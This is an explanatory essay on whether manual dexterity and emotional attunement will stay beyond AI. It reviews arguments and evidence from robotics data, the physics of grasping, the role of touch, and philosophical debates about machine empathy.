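# Are physical dexterity and emotional attunement durable limits on AI?

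## What the question means and how it can be tested

People often name physical dexterity and emotional attunement as abilities that artificial intelligence (AI) will not take over. Dexterity is, roughly, skill with the hands, and attunement is skill with other people's feelings. The usual claim is that computers may come to write, calculate and program better than people but will lack these skills, so plumbers, nurses and therapists will keep their work while clerks and programmers may lose theirs. Some people mean that machines lack these skills now. Others mean that machines will never have them, which is a much stronger claim and needs different evidence.

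### Who relies on the claim

In *The Hottest Jobs for 2026* (2026), Auburn University career advisers told students that the job market was moving toward emotional intelligence and "physical world skills", and presented both as things AI cannot copy. Some young people already choose careers on this assumption. Yoder (2026), in *Fearing AI, young workers retrain for hands-on jobs*, described Keon Davis, a marketing student who became a primary school teacher after watching ChatGPT automate tasks from his summer internship. Davis said of winning children's trust and helping them believe in themselves, "Stuff like that cannot be automated." Teachers of Tomorrow, a teacher training programme, had 30 percent more applications in 2026 than in 2025, and its chief executive said many entrants feared that AI would eliminate their old jobs. As Yoder noted, nobody has good figures on how many people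 change careers for this reason.

John Zink of the PHCC Educational Foundation, quoted in Axios' *Gen Z is building an AI-resistant college backup plan* (2026), said AI can't run pipe or install heating and cooling systems. The MIT economist David Autor made a more careful case in a Guardian interview summarised by MIT News. He argued that hands-on jobs demand judgement, dexterity and adaptability in changing surroundings, a combination that is very challenging for robotics. Zink's remark is about what AI can do now, while Autor gives a reason for the difficulty, so we can check whether that reason still holds.

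Georgia Gould, England's schools minister, defended plans to draw more pupils into arts and vocational subjects by saying they will need "human skills" in a world of AI (Whittaker, 2026, *Human skills matter 'deeply' in a world of AI, says minister*). Labour forecasters also rely on this claim. McKinsey's *Human skills in the age of automation* rated empathy and leadership least likely to be affected by automation in Europe. The World Economic Forum's *These are the jobs that AI can't replace* (2023) and Indeed Hiring Lab (2025) are among the published lists of skills considered safe.

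In *Artificial Intelligence (AI) exposure categories*, the US Bureau of Labor Statistics sorted 831 occupations into four levels of exposure to AI, for use in career planning. It warned that "low" exposure does not mean an occupation is safe from future technological change. The theoretical scores behind the categories assume AI from mid-2023 or earlier, and most of the sources deal only with language models, which are programs that work with text. A roofer's low score therefore mainly reflects the fact that a text program cannot lay a roof, and is weak evidence about whether a robot could.

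### Dexterity, attunement and perceived empathy

Dexterity is skill in grasping, moving and working on objects by hand or gripper, including soft, slippery and fragile ones. O*NET's *Browse by Abilities*, part of the US Labor Department's occupational database, splits the human skill into finger dexterity (precise, coordinated finger movements on very small objects), manual dexterity (quick movements of the hand, the hand and arm, or both hands) and arm-hand steadiness. Roboticists add force to the definition. *Dexterous Manipulation through Imitation Learning* (2025), a survey of the field, defines dexterous manipulation as controlling and turning objects through coordinated finger movements while adjusting how hard the fingers press. Someone peeling a boiled egg, for example, can make the right movements and still tear the white by pressing too hard.

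Whether dexterity requires a humanlike hand is a separate question. Fabisch, Zai El Amri and colleagues (2025) point out in *Do Robots Really Need Anthropomorphic Hands?* that a suction-based tool won the Amazon Picking Challenge, a robotics contest, and that a body-powered hook won the arm-prosthesis race at the Cybathlon, a competition for assistive devices. It makes more sense to judge dexterity by what happens to the object than by how closely the tool resembles a hand.

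Attunement means noticing another person's emotional state and adjusting to it as a conversation goes on. For example, a nurse sees a patient go quiet at the word "biopsy", stops explaining the timetable and sits down. Workplace experts in ABC News' *The skills people still perform better than AI, according to workplace experts* (2026) described similar skills when they spoke of interpreting body language and working out what a person has left unsaid. Attunement takes at least two turns, because one person's emotional state has to change and the other person has to respond to the change.

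Perceived empathy is how far a person judges a reply to be understanding, sharing and caring, regardless of what the sender feels. If a woman writes online that her dog has died and rates a stranger's four-sentence answer six out of seven for understanding, the six records her judgement. A single kind letter can get a high rating without any attunement, since its writer has not adjusted to anything. A friend who notices that someone is talking himself into a rage, and tells him so, may be very attuned and still get a low rating that evening.

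The word "empathy" covers several things. In the Association for Psychological Science's *Seeking Empathy in the Age of AI*, the psychologist Mark Davis remarks that everybody has a definition and nobody agrees. He and his coauthors want researchers to name the particular process they mean. Three processes matter here. Cognitive empathy is understanding a feeling (Davis's group calls this perspective taking), affective empathy is sharing it (vicarious affect), and motivational empathy is caring about the person who has it (sympathy or compassion). When a colleague loses his job, cognitive empathy is working out that he is more ashamed than worried about money, affective empathy is feeling one's own stomach sink, and motivational empathy is wanting him to be all right strongly enough to act.

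All three describe the person who responds, while perceived empathy describes how the response seems to the person who receives it. These often differ among human beings. An exhausted doctor may care a great deal and sound curt, and a good salesman may sound warm without caring. So a high rating cannot prove that an AI system feels anything, and proof that it feels nothing would not show that its replies fail to comfort. The preprint *Rethinking empathy in the age of AI* proposes defining empathy by the functions it serves in different kinds of relationship, because researchers' own definitions clash with how people experience it. Under that definition, the responder's inner life matters only as far as a particular function depends on it.

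### Three kinds of limit

A durable limit is a shortfall with a cause that more data, computing power and engineering would not remove. A long record of failure does not by itself establish such a cause. In the ABC News story, the workforce specialist Maria Flynn uses a similar phrase, "durable skills", for skills that hold their value for workers through economic and technological change. Even without a durable limit on AI, a skill can keep its market value for years because machines that can do the same work are too expensive.

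Shortfalls also differ in kind. An ability limit means AI cannot do the task even under favourable test conditions. A reliability limit means AI can do the task, but not often, fast, cheaply or safely enough to be useful. An acceptance limit means AI does the task well, but people want a human to do it.

Suppose a robot in a quiet laboratory folds nine shirts out of ten neatly, drops the tenth, and needs several minutes for each. It shows no ability limit, but whether it shows a reliability limit depends on who owns it. A commercial laundry would probably send it back. In *Where Autonomy Works*, a review of robot capabilities for the research group Epoch AI, Rivière and Denain (2026) reason that a home robot working while its owner is out could be five times slower than a person without losing its value. They suggest that success above 90 percent at folding laundry and cleaning would open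 a large consumer market even at about $20,000 a robot. For picking goods of varying weight and fragility in a warehouse, they put the required success rate above 99 percent.

A widower might find a condolence message consoling, then learn that a chatbot wrote it and wish his sister had written to him instead. The message passes the ability test but meets an acceptance limit. Marco Iansiti of Harvard Business School describes the same preference during a hospital stay, when he found a nurse's care a godsend and would not have let a robot do the same thing. Emotional tasks can also run into reliability limits. A chatbot that comforts thousands of people and then encourages one of them to self-harm has the ability but is not safe enough.

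The three kinds of limit respond to different remedies. Engineering is the natural remedy for poor reliability. It does much less for an acceptance limit, where the work is already good, though habit, price or a shortage of nurses may change what people want. An ability limit lasts only if something in the task itself is impossible for machines, and anyone who claims this has to identify what it is.

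### How machines learn these tasks

Most of the systems in this debate are neural networks, computer programs whose behaviour depends on a very large set of numbers. Engineers supply examples, called training data, instead of writing rules by hand, and an automatic procedure adjusts the numbers until the network's output fits the examples closely.

In robotics, a policy is the program or neural network that repeatedly turns what a robot senses, such as camera images and joint positions, into its next movement until the task ends. One common way to train a policy is with demonstrations, which are recordings of a person steering a robot through a task. In Scientific American's *He built the ultimate test for humanoid robots*, the test's designer said that somebody operates the robot remotely through the task hundreds of times, and then a team trains a model on the recordings.

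A vision-language-action model, or VLA, has broader training. Engineers train it on images and text and then on demonstrations, and it outputs robot movements. Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, writes that such policies "map camera images and an instruction directly to robot-arm motions". A general-purpose AI model is a large model, such as Claude, GPT or Gemini, that was not built for robots. Researchers can still use one to control a robot, either by letting it command the arm itself or by having it supervise a VLA and reject movements that look likely to fail.

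The remaining terms describe how much help a system had beforehand. Fine-tuning is further training of an already trained network on a smaller set of examples, usually for one task. A zero-shot attempt is made without any training or practice on that task. Transfer is success with objects, places or tasks that were not in the training data. A robot trained on one shop's shirts in one room shows transfer if it then folds a stranger's shirts in the stranger's flat. If it folds only the shop's shirts in the room where it learned, nobody knows whether it can fold other shirts. Rivière and Denain advise readers not to assume transfer unless a trial explicitly shows it.

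### What each kind of evidence can show

To show that a limit is durable, one must identify a cause that will make it last, and arguments are the only evidence that can supply one. One such argument starts from Moravec's paradox, the old observation that machines struggle with much that people find effortless. Another starts from the thesis that empathy requires feeling. These arguments depend on their premises, and their conclusions are often narrower than they sound. If machines do not feel, it follows that they lack affective empathy, but not that a grieving person gets nothing from talking to one. Even a convincing argument that a task is hard does not show how long it will stay hard.

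Past forecasts can help test the arguments. If earlier writers declared a skill safe from automation for a stated reason, later events may show whether the reason was sound. But a correct forecast is hard to interpret, because the task may have been truly difficult, or workers may have been cheap and nobody tried very hard to automate it. Official projections have a related weakness. In *Artificial Intelligence (AI) impacts on employment projections*, the Bureau of Labor Statistics explains that it assumes technology will progress in line with historical experience. It says this assumption has generally proven strong, but that AI has raised the prospect of faster progress.

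One genuine success in a laboratory trial is enough to disprove a claim that robots cannot do a task. A failure is much less informative, because it shows only that a particular robot, with its particular training, could not do the task at that time. For a success to count, a reader needs to know how many attempts there were, whether a person was secretly controlling the robot, and what people did to reset the scene between attempts. Short edited videos leave most of that out.

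Trials with real robots are also expensive, which keeps them small. In *How do We Quantify Progress in Robotics?*, a robotics blogger favours tournaments, in which judges compare competing systems with one another, because they need fewer costly runs. However, no two evaluations are the same. Another problem arose in RoboArena, which depends on volunteers to compare pairs of policies. *What Do Robotics Leaderboards Tell Us About The State of Robot Learning?* reports that some teams volunteered and then often left their assigned comparisons unfinished, which the blogger counts as gaming the benchmark.

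Commercial use is the best test of reliability, because customers notice dropped parcels and stop paying. Rivière and Denain rate each task on a five-step scale: early research, significant limits in the laboratory, validated in the laboratory, pilot deployment and production deployment. To reach the last step, a robot must have proven economic value and meet the safety and quality standards of its field. They exclude robots that follow a fixed script or a remote operator, which rules out most industrial robots now in use. Commercial evidence also has limits. Companies choose which numbers to publish, and a warehouse owner can rearrange the building to suit the robot, so success there may not carry over to a kitchen that a family will not rearrange. The lack of a product is weak evidence that robots can't do a task, since the reason may be price, regulation or too few interested buyers.

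Researchers usually test emotional skill with rating experiments. The psychologist Mark Thornton describes the standard design in *Reframing the Performance and Ethics of Empathic AI* (2026). Researchers prompt a language model to answer short emotional passages, collect people's answers to the same passages, and ask third parties to judge both. In a blind rating, the judges don't know whether a person or an AI wrote the reply. If researchers then tell some raters who or what the author is, the change in the score is the label effect. Another design lets people choose whose reply they want. *AI-Generated Empathy* (Ong, Goldenberg and colleagues, 2026) rightly treats ratings of the words, the label effect and the preference for a source as separate results, because the three need not agree. Ratings of the words bear on ability, while the other two results bear on acceptance.

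A blind rating measures little more than how empathetic a piece of text seems to a judge, who is often not the person in distress. A single reply cannot show attunement, and text leaves out tone of voice, silence and touch.

Only a trial that measures outcomes can show whether support helps. Researchers randomly assign people to, for example, a chatbot, a human counsellor or a waiting list, and weeks later measure symptoms, loneliness or contact with friends. They need these measures because people might rate a system built to make them feel understood highly and still be worse off months later. Desmond Ong, a psychologist at the University of Texas at Austin, told the Association for Psychological Science that human connection requires exposure to disagreement and feedback, which such a system may not provide.

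Trials of this kind are slow, so the model under test may be out of date before the results appear. A trial that compares a chatbot only with a waiting list can show whether it is better than no treatment, but finding out whether it could replace a counsellor requires a trial that compares it with one.

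## Why handling objects is thought to be hard for machines

It is easier to get a robot to choose chess moves that beat a grandmaster than to get it to move the pieces. People explain this with four arguments, which concern evolution, skills that nobody can put into words, missing data and touch. If dexterity is a durable limit on AI, one of them should explain why.

### Moravec's evolutionary argument

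In his 1988 book *Mind Children*, the roboticist Hans Moravec wrote that computers could fairly easily match adults at intelligence tests or draughts, but that it was difficult or impossible to give them a one-year-old's perception and mobility. People now call this Moravec's paradox. He explained it by evolution. Natural selection has worked on perception and movement for about a billion years, but on abstract thought for perhaps less than 100,000. The longer selection works on a skill, he argued, the more unconscious knowledge the brain holds about it and the less effort it takes us. Moravec concluded that effort is a bad guide to difficulty. Picking up a cup feels easier than algebra because we inherit much more of the ability it requires. A machine doesn't inherit that ability, so algebra should be the easier task for it.

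The argument implies that machines will match people at reasoning well before they match them at perception and movement. It gives no dates and does not imply a durable limit. Engineers do not have to repeat evolution's search, and the human body already proves that a physical system can handle objects well. Slow computers also caused some of the difficulty in 1988. The philosopher John Danaher noted in an essay for IEET, a technology think tank, that computing power has since grown so much that it may no longer be the obstacle.

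### Did anyone test the paradox?

Arvind Narayanan, a computer scientist at Princeton, argues in *Fact checking Moravec's paradox* that nobody ever tested the paradox. A proper test would take a sample of tasks, measure how hard each is for people and for AI, and plot the two measures against each other. The result would depend on which tasks go into the sample, and Narayanan sorts the possible tasks into four groups.

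| | Easy for AI | Hard for AI |
|---|---|---|
| **Easy for people** | judging how bright an image is; noughts and crosses | playing football |
| **Hard for people** | searching the web | predicting hit songs or share prices; reading undeciphered scripts |

AI researchers care about tasks that are easy for people and hard for AI, such as football, because people prove that the skill is learnable. They also care about tasks that are hard for people and easy for AI, such as web search, because these are so useful. They have little reason to discuss tasks that are easy for both, such as the thousands of trivial ones programmers solve every day, or tasks that are hard for both, such as predicting hit songs. Suppose a list has 100 tasks, 25 of each kind. Across the whole list, how hard a task is for people does not predict how hard it is for AI. If the 50 tasks that researchers ignore are removed,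 every remaining task is easy for one and hard for the other, and Moravec's paradox looks like a law only because of that selection.

Narayanan also doubts the evolutionary story. The reasoning programs that Moravec admired, such as STRIPS from the 1970s, solved puzzles like stacking blocks under fixed rules but broke down in messier settings. Reasoning in the open world needs common sense, which believers in the paradox also list as hard for AI. Narayanan suspects that abstract reasoning may not be a separate skill that a machine could learn without the older abilities it depends on. He adds that building AI that can replace human experts in open-ended fields such as law or scientific research is "still very much unsolved".

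Results from 2026 have made part of that premise outdated. In *Quantifying the mathocalypse* (2026), djbinder counted 32 of the 100 most-discussed open problems in mathematics that were resolved within six months, during a wave of AI results. Narayanan could partly explain this, because he suggests that AI reasoning is weak where answers can't be checked quickly, and mathematics has proof checkers. *TasteVal* (2026), by Jaffe and Sherburn, is harder for him to explain. On eight open-ended AI research tasks, Claude Opus 5.5 chose the experiments and drew the conclusions, and it used experimental computing power 2.3 times as efficiently as the best human attempt from a pool of 24 experts. Neither result covers law or management, but "very much unsolved" no longer describes scientific research.

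Robots have not kept pace. In Quanta Magazine's *Why Do Humanoid Robots Still Struggle With the Small Stuff?* (2026), developers of two leading humanoid robots, Atlas and Digit, said their machines still could not be relied on to handle any given staircase or doorway. Moravec's ordering has therefore held up better for this pair of skills than Narayanan expected. Narayanan's point about selection still holds, since one pair of skills cannot establish a general law. His warning that the paradox gives false comfort about robots and jobs also holds, because image recognition was once a standard example of a task that was hard for machines, and it improved abruptly around 2012.

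### Knowing more than we can tell

In *The Tacit Dimension* (1966), the philosopher Michael Polanyi summed up his thesis as "We can know more than we can tell". Most cyclists, for example, cannot say how they stay upright. David Autor brought the idea into economics in 2014 under the name "Polanyi's paradox". In his lecture slides *LAIbor Economics* (2026), Autor defines explicit knowledge as fully specified rules and procedures, and tacit knowledge as knowledge that nobody has spelled out and that people often pick up through immersion and practice.

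The argument against automation is that programmers can only automate a task by writing down its rules, and people cannot state the rules for much of what they do with their hands, so nobody can automate that work. Physical Intelligence's *Moravec's Paradox and the Robot Olympics* (2025), from a company that trains robot models, compares programming a robot with telling someone in words how to play the violin. Even an expert's instructions are only a starting point, and the student still has to practise. A robot starts with less skill than the student, because it does not yet know how to hold anything.

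The weak premise is that machines need someone to write down the rules. This was true of ordinary software, but neural networks learn from examples, so nobody has to state the rules. Autor allowed for this in 2014, when he described machine learning as an attempt to infer the rules that people apply without understanding them. The economist Talamàs (2026) goes further in *Transformative AI and Firms*, saying that AI frees machines from the need for codified knowledge in both manual and office work.

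Driving shows how the argument can fail. Lowney recounts in *The Rise of the Machine* (2026) that the philosopher Hubert Dreyfus thought computers could never drive, because driving depends on skills that nobody can spell out as instructions. The sociologist Harry Collins reached the same conclusion from a different theory of tacit knowledge. Robot taxis now carry passengers in several American cities, with remote staff to guide them through unfamiliar situations.

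Polanyi's point therefore implies that hand-written programs will be bad at handling objects, and that learned ones will do well where they have enough examples. The limit is durable for hand-written programs, but for learned ones it lasts only until somebody records the examples.

### The shortage of examples

Physical Intelligence interprets Moravec's paradox as a problem of missing data. The web is full of worked mathematics, but nobody posts instructions for moving an arm to clean a greasy pan, because everyone already knows how and nobody could explain it. As evidence, the company compares two models fine-tuned on a set of awkward household jobs. Its π0.6 model, which had already trained on a wide range of robot tasks, succeeded 52 percent of the time on average. A model without that earlier robot training succeeded at none of the jobs. This is good evidence that robot data helps, but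 it cannot show that data is the only thing missing.

Ken Goldberg (2025), a roboticist at the University of California, Berkeley, estimates the shortage of robot training data in *Good Old Fashioned Engineering Can Close the 100,000 Year “Data Gap”*. He assumes that capable general models need data on the scale of the internet. A person would need about 100,000 years to read or view the data used to train a large model on text and images. Training a robot takes video together with the robot's motion commands, and the largest such dataset then on record held about one year of it. He concludes that, at the current rate of collection, a general-purpose robot would be 100,000 years away.

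It is easy to check the larger figure. Language models process text in tokens, which are words or pieces of words. Sawtell-Rickson (2026), in *The Scale of Robot Training*, assumes 1.3 tokens per word and a reading speed of 300 words a minute:

- 300 words × 1.3 = 390 tokens a minute
- 390 × 60 = 23,400 tokens an hour
- 23,400 × 8,766 hours = about 205 million tokens a year, for a reader who never sleeps

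The biggest models now train on tens of trillions of tokens, according to *How to Train Your Robot* (Potter, 2026). Dividing 20 trillion by 205 million gives about 98,000 years, close to Goldberg's figure. But the result depends heavily on the model chosen. GPT-3, an influential 2020 language model, trained on about 300 billion tokens, which gives under 1,500 years.

Inferring a long wait from the size of the gap is weaker, because it assumes that nobody will collect data faster. Ambi Robotics, which Goldberg co-founded, gathered 22 years of data in four years from machines that sort parcels. Generalist AI's *GEN-0 / Embodied Foundation Models That Scale with Physical Interaction* declared that robotics was "No Longer Limited By Data" when the company had 270,000 hours, and its *GEN-1* puts the total at more than half a million, or 57 years. O'Shei (2026), in *NVIDIA opens 100,000 hours of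 human motion data*, describes a collection of a million hours, or 114 years. The gap between that and 100,000 years is less than a thousandfold.

Not all of these hours show robots, however. GEN-1's general training data includes no robots, and the NVIDIA collection is video of people with tracking of their heads and hands. It does not record touch or the forces at a robot's joints. The largest open dataset of robots doing tasks has only 3,500 hours, according to the newsletter Understanding AI.

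*How can we get enough data to train a robot GPT?*, a post by the roboticist Chris Paxton on the blog It Can Think, shows how quickly the time needed to collect training data falls under more favorable assumptions. Paxton supposes that training takes two trillion tokens and that a robot yields ten useful tokens a second, so one robot would need about 6,300 years. He multiplies by roughly ten, because no robot collects useful data all day, and rounds up to 70,000. A thousand robots cut that to 70 years. Ten years of simulated data for each year of robot data cuts it to 7, and ten years of human video to 0.7. Paxton puts the cost at about a billion dollars. He acknowledges that the savings may not multiply like this if the main difficulty is the contact between the gripper and the object.

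Sergey Levine of Physical Intelligence estimates a much smaller gap. Wing's *The Data Pyramid in Robotics* quotes him as saying his company's data was between ten and a hundred times smaller than the datasets used to train models on several kinds of media. Nobody knows how much robot data is enough, so it is unclear which comparison is right. People need far less data. The Dwarkesh Podcast points out that a person can learn to steer an unfamiliar robot arm within hours, which suggests that the need for enormous datasets comes from today's training methods and could shrink as methods improve.

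If the data argument is right, robots will improve fastest at tasks where recordings are easy to collect. The argument implies a delay, and Goldberg accepts that data will eventually produce general-purpose robots. He questions only when. He advises putting robots to work now on narrow jobs, using conventional engineering alongside learning, so that they collect data while they earn money.

### Why simulation works better for walking than for grasping

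A simulator could in principle supply endless cheap training data, and for walking it does. Understanding AI reports that the robot maker Figure had a virtual copy of its humanoid practice walking millions of times, and the resulting policy worked on the real robot. Skild, another robotics company, trained a model for the equivalent of 1,000 years in simulation, and the model could still control a four-legged robot after engineers sawed its legs in half.

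Grasping differs from walking because small errors in position turn into large errors in force. If a walking robot's foot lands a centimetre from its target, it is still on the floor, the floor neither moves nor breaks, and the robot can correct its balance on the next step. If a gripper's finger stops a centimetre short of a glass, it never touches the glass. If the robot tries to move the finger past the surface, the finger pushes against the glass, and a stiff finger pushes very hard. With an illustrative stiffness of 10 newtons per millimetre, an error of one millimetre adds 10 newtons, and one centimetre adds 100, about the weight of a 10-kilogram sack.

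The force needed to grip an object depends on friction. Two fingers can hold an object if 2μN is at least W, where N is the force from each finger, W is the object's weight and μ is the coefficient of friction, a number that describes how well the surfaces grip. A 300-gram glass weighs about 3 newtons, so if μ is 0.5, each finger must press with 3 newtons. If the glass is wet and μ falls to 0.2, each finger needs 7.5 newtons, and the grip that held the dry glass is too weak. Pressing harder works for a sturdy glass but would crush a ripe tomato. Soft objects also change shape when handled. A wet shirt, unlike a plate, takes a new form each time a robot touches it.

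Goldberg names the same three difficulties for simulators: contacts that keep changing, small deformations, and friction that depends on microscopic features of the surface. He notes that an error of less than a millimetre can make a robot drop a glass of water. Some researchers hope to overcome this by training models in many varied simulations. According to Understanding AI, a project at the Allen Institute for AI generated 5,704 hours of simulated handling in 94,200 virtual environments, and the trained model could then put a real apple on a real plate. The researchers left out cloth, rope, food and fitting pegs into holes, which they described as open challenges.

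Engineers have known for more than 40 years how to control force in a familiar task. According to Quanta Magazine, they program the robot's arm to behave as if it had a spring and a shock absorber attached. When the robot writes on a whiteboard, for example, the arm is soft in the direction that presses the marker into the board and stiff along the board. This method requires detailed knowledge of the robot, the surroundings and the task. Many recent systems instead learn which positions to move to, and they move slowly, which keeps unwanted forces small. Moving faster would make them less reliable, though better force sensing and more flexible hardware could ease this limit.

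Experts disagree about whether more data would be enough. MIT CSAIL's *MIT roboticists debate the future of robotics* describes a 2025 debate among six leading roboticists on this question. One of them, Frank Park of Seoul National University, later told Quanta Magazine that the vision-language-action (VLA) approach is "doomed to fail". He wants to replace it with models that can learn basic physics such as force and acceleration. His objection is to one design and leaves open whether another would work.

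### The argument from touch

The best-known case against learning dexterity from video is *Why Today's Humanoids Won't Learn Dexterity*, a September 2025 essay by Rodney Brooks, who co-founded the company that makes the Roomba vacuum cleaner. Brooks was responding to companies such as Tesla and Figure, which planned to train humanoid robots on recordings of people at work. He has a stake in this, since his current company builds wheeled warehouse robots.

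Brooks argues that machine learning succeeded with speech, images and text because engineers already knew how to record those signals and prepare them in ways that suit human perception. Speech systems, for example, use processing methods that telephone engineers developed to keep voices intelligible. Nobody has a comparable technology for recording, storing and replaying touch, and human dexterity depends on touch. He concludes that no amount of video will give a network the touch signal it needs.

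His evidence for the importance of touch comes from physiology. The hairless skin of a human hand has about 17,000 receptors that respond to light pressure, with about 1,000 at each fingertip. Some, called Meissner corpuscles, pick up the faint vibrations of an object that is starting to slip, so a person can tighten their grip before it falls. Sensors in the muscles and tendons add information about force.

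Brooks also describes two films from Roland Johansson's laboratory at Umeå University in Sweden. In one, a woman takes a match from a box and lights it in seven seconds. In the other, with her fingertips numbed by an anaesthetic, she repeatedly fails to pick up a match, fumbles to turn it the right way round, and takes four times as long. Losing touch in her fingertips made her slower and clumsier, but she still lit the match, helped by the feeling in the rest of her hand and a lifetime of practice. This suggests that a lack of touch would limit a robot's reliability more than the range of tasks it can do.

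Remote control gives another reason to think robots can do a good deal without touch. Potter notes that the people who steer robots to make demonstrations often get no tactile feedback. Yet Russ Tedrake of MIT told Quanta Magazine that existing hardware is "incredibly capable" when a human operates it. If an operator can do a job without tactile feedback, lack of touch is not what stops the robot from doing it alone. Operators have limits too, though. Brooks quotes the roboticist Benjie Holson, who guesses from videos that robots trained on such demonstrations are precise to within one to three centimetres, which is enough for folding towels but not for threading a needle.

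Since Brooks wrote, NVIDIA has reported that adding more first-person human video predictably improves robot dexterity, and some laboratory robots have handled delicate objects using only cameras. These results count against the claim that video teaches nothing useful about dexterity, but they do not show that video alone can give a robot human-level skill. Researchers have also started to record touch. *EgoExplorer* (Zhang, 2026) describes a wearable system that captured 100 hours of video, body movement, finger movement and touch together, compared with NVIDIA's million hours without touch.

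Brooks predicts that robots trained only on what cameras see will be far less dexterous than human hands, and that the first profitable humanoid with even minimal dexterity is more than ten years away. But he is forecasting a delay, since he expects plenty of humanoid robots within fifteen years, though he thinks they will look quite unlike today's. He objects to the sensors and training data of current machines, and engineers can change both.

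## Arguments that a machine cannot give real empathy

Better sensors and more recordings would answer most of the objections to dexterous robots, but some philosophers and psychologists think no amount of data would give real empathy to a machine that feels nothing and gives up nothing by listening. The worry is common in medicine. *Exploring the Ethical Challenges of Conversational AI in Mental Health Care*, a review of 101 articles, found that 29 of them discussed empathy or a lack of humanness. In one study it covers, a psychiatrist said they would feel lonely if they sought help and were offered a robot.

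People who share this worry draw different conclusions from it. If AI cannot empathise at all, that is a limit on its ability. If AI expresses empathy well but its empathy is worth less than a person's, that is at most a limit on people's acceptance of it. If it is wrong to use machines this way, people have a reason to hold back, but this does not limit AI itself.

### Weizenbaum and ELIZA

Joseph Weizenbaum, a computer scientist at MIT, built the first famous chatbot and later became one of its critics. Weizenbaum (1966) explained in *ELIZA* that the program looked up each word of a typed sentence in a list of keywords and chose the highest-ranked match. Each keyword came with patterns for splitting sentences and templates for building replies from the pieces. One pattern matched any sentence with "you" somewhere before "me". Given "It seems that you hate me", the program kept only "hate"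 and put it into a template to make "What makes you think I hate you". It would have done the same with a nonsense word in place of "hate". In his sample conversation, a user types that her boyfriend says she is depressed, and ELIZA replies that it is sorry to hear it.

Weizenbaum had ELIZA imitate a psychotherapist because a therapist can seem to know almost nothing about the world. If a patient mentions a long boat ride and the therapist says "Tell me about boats", the patient assumes that the therapist has a reason for asking. Weizenbaum pointed out that this assumption preserves the speaker's "sense of being heard and understood". He added that this sense may be an illusion between people too. So it was clear by 1966 that perceived empathy does not require a listener who understands.

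He was startled by how quickly users became emotionally involved, according to *The Limits of Computation*, an essay on his work. Some of his colleagues were pleased. The New Republic's *Does It Hold Up?* recounts that they predicted cheap automated therapy for everyone, and that the astronomer Carl Sagan believed in it. Weizenbaum argued against it in his 1976 book *Computer Power and Human Reason* and in the dispute that followed. His argument runs roughly as follows:

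1. A computer learns about the world differently from a person, so its intelligence will always be alien to some human concerns.
2. Some work, such as psychotherapy, depends on one person treating another as a whole person.
3. Patients whom a machine treats will come to see themselves as objects.
4. Therefore people ought not to give this work to computers, even if the computers get the right answers.

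This conclusion is a moral one. In *A Response to John McCarthy* (1976), his reply to the AI pioneer's harsh review of his book, Weizenbaum repeated that he could see no way to set a limit on a computer's intelligence. McCarthy saw no objection to a machine therapist that cured people. Weizenbaum replied that lobotomy also "cures" certain mental disorders, but harms both the patient and the surgeon.

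The argument depends most on the third premise, which predicts how patients will see themselves. Weizenbaum called it his fear and gave no measurements. Someone who tells a chatbot about a divorce might feel like an object, or might feel much as they would after writing in a diary. Another of his reasons, quoted in The New Republic, is that "we do not now have any ways of making computers wise", so the advice that follows holds only until somebody finds a way.

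### Does empathy require feeling?

Montemayor, Halpern and Fairweather (2021), in *In principle obstacles for empathic AI*, make a claim about ability. They call empathic AI "impossible, immoral, or both" and say that better design or more computing power would not help. They limit the claim to medical care, and argue for impossibility like this:

1. Clinical empathy means imagining how a situation feels to this particular patient, guided by the clinician's own emotional response.
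2. An AI system has no such response. It can only compare the patient with a representation of similar cases and infer what the patient probably feels.
3. People do not empathise by inference of this kind.
4. Therefore AI cannot empathise, however good its inferences are.

Montemayor and colleagues take the third premise from the philosopher Ludwig Wittgenstein. People don't work out that they are sad by noticing that their head is hanging. Montemayor and colleagues argue that if people don't learn about their own sadness by observing themselves, they don't recognise it in others by matching expressions against their own. They accept that AI may become quite good at cognitive empathy, but compare it to psychopathic patients, who can read other people very well and feel no remorse.

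People who make this argument think real empathy matters because it improves treatment. A patient may say anxiously that her headache "just kept coming back" and wait to see how the doctor reacts before she says more. Patients follow only about half of medical recommendations, and trust in the doctor is the best predictor of whether they follow them. People with cancer cope better after the diagnosis if they sensed that the doctor was empathising with them. This evidence comes from human clinicians, so it leaves open whether a machine could also make patients feel accompanied.

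Montemayor and colleagues also weaken their own case. Replying to the objection that they have merely applied an old puzzle about conscious experience to empathy, they write that "the provider of empathy needs no qualitative states", meaning that giving empathy need not feel like anything in particular. The giver must instead follow the patient's emotional shifts attentively, out of a motive to help. They say that even a conscious machine without this motive would not meet the requirement. But following someone's emotional shifts is attunement, and observers can check whether a system does it.

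Montemayor and colleagues argue that a system with no intention to help can care for people only by accident. But a thermostat reliably keeps a room warm without intending to. If training reliably makes a system respond to what matters to a patient, its success is no accident, even if it has no intention to help. They also assume that AI works by applying rules to cases. Like the argument from tacit knowledge, this fits hand-written programs much better than networks that learn from examples.

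Other writers make the simpler claim that empathy requires feeling. *Empathetic AI has more to do with psychopathy than emotional intelligence*, a philosopher's article in The Conversation, argues that to empathise is to feel what it is like to have the other person's emotion. *Considering the Role of Human Empathy in AI-Driven Therapy* adds that current AI shares neither joy nor sorrow, so a reply that claims to share them is untruthful. Even if machines feel nothing, this shows only that they lack affective empathy. But *Empathy in AI for Health and Care Settings*, a plan for a review of the field, notes that medicine mostly defines empathy as understanding a patient's feelings and communicating that understanding, which AI can plausibly do.

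Montemayor and colleagues also make a moral argument that does not depend on these definitions. They say simulated empathy misleads patients because it triggers responses that evolved for dealing with other people. A machine might comfort someone with dementia who takes it for a person, but the comfort would rest on deception. They object less when patients know the source is a machine, and accept that a program could help people think about their emotions, like a smart journal, but they object to calling this empathy. They fear the label would lower people's expectations of human care when health systems are already short of money for staff.

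### Empathy as something that costs

Perry (2023), in *AI will never convey the essence of human empathy*, bases her case on what empathy costs. Anat Perry is a psychologist at the Hebrew University of Jerusalem, and her argument does not depend on AI writing worse replies. In outline:

1. Empathy costs people time, attention and emotional energy, so they cannot give it to everyone.
2. When somebody chooses to give it, the recipient learns that she matters to that person.
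3. An AI reply costs the sender nothing, and anyone who asks can have one.
4. Therefore an AI reply cannot show the recipient that she matters, however well it reads.

Some arguments concern what a machine's empathy is worth. The psychologist Molly Crockett distinguishes "thin" from "thick" empathy, according to the Association for Psychological Science. Perry's *Empathy as a predictive signal* (2026) explains why the effort behind empathy should matter. Real empathy changes what people expect about closeness and future commitment, and it does this less well when it becomes effortless, automated or outsourced. A friend who stays on the phone until two in the morning would probably also drive you to hospital next month, whereas a chatbot's patience at that hour suggests only that it will probably still be patient next month.

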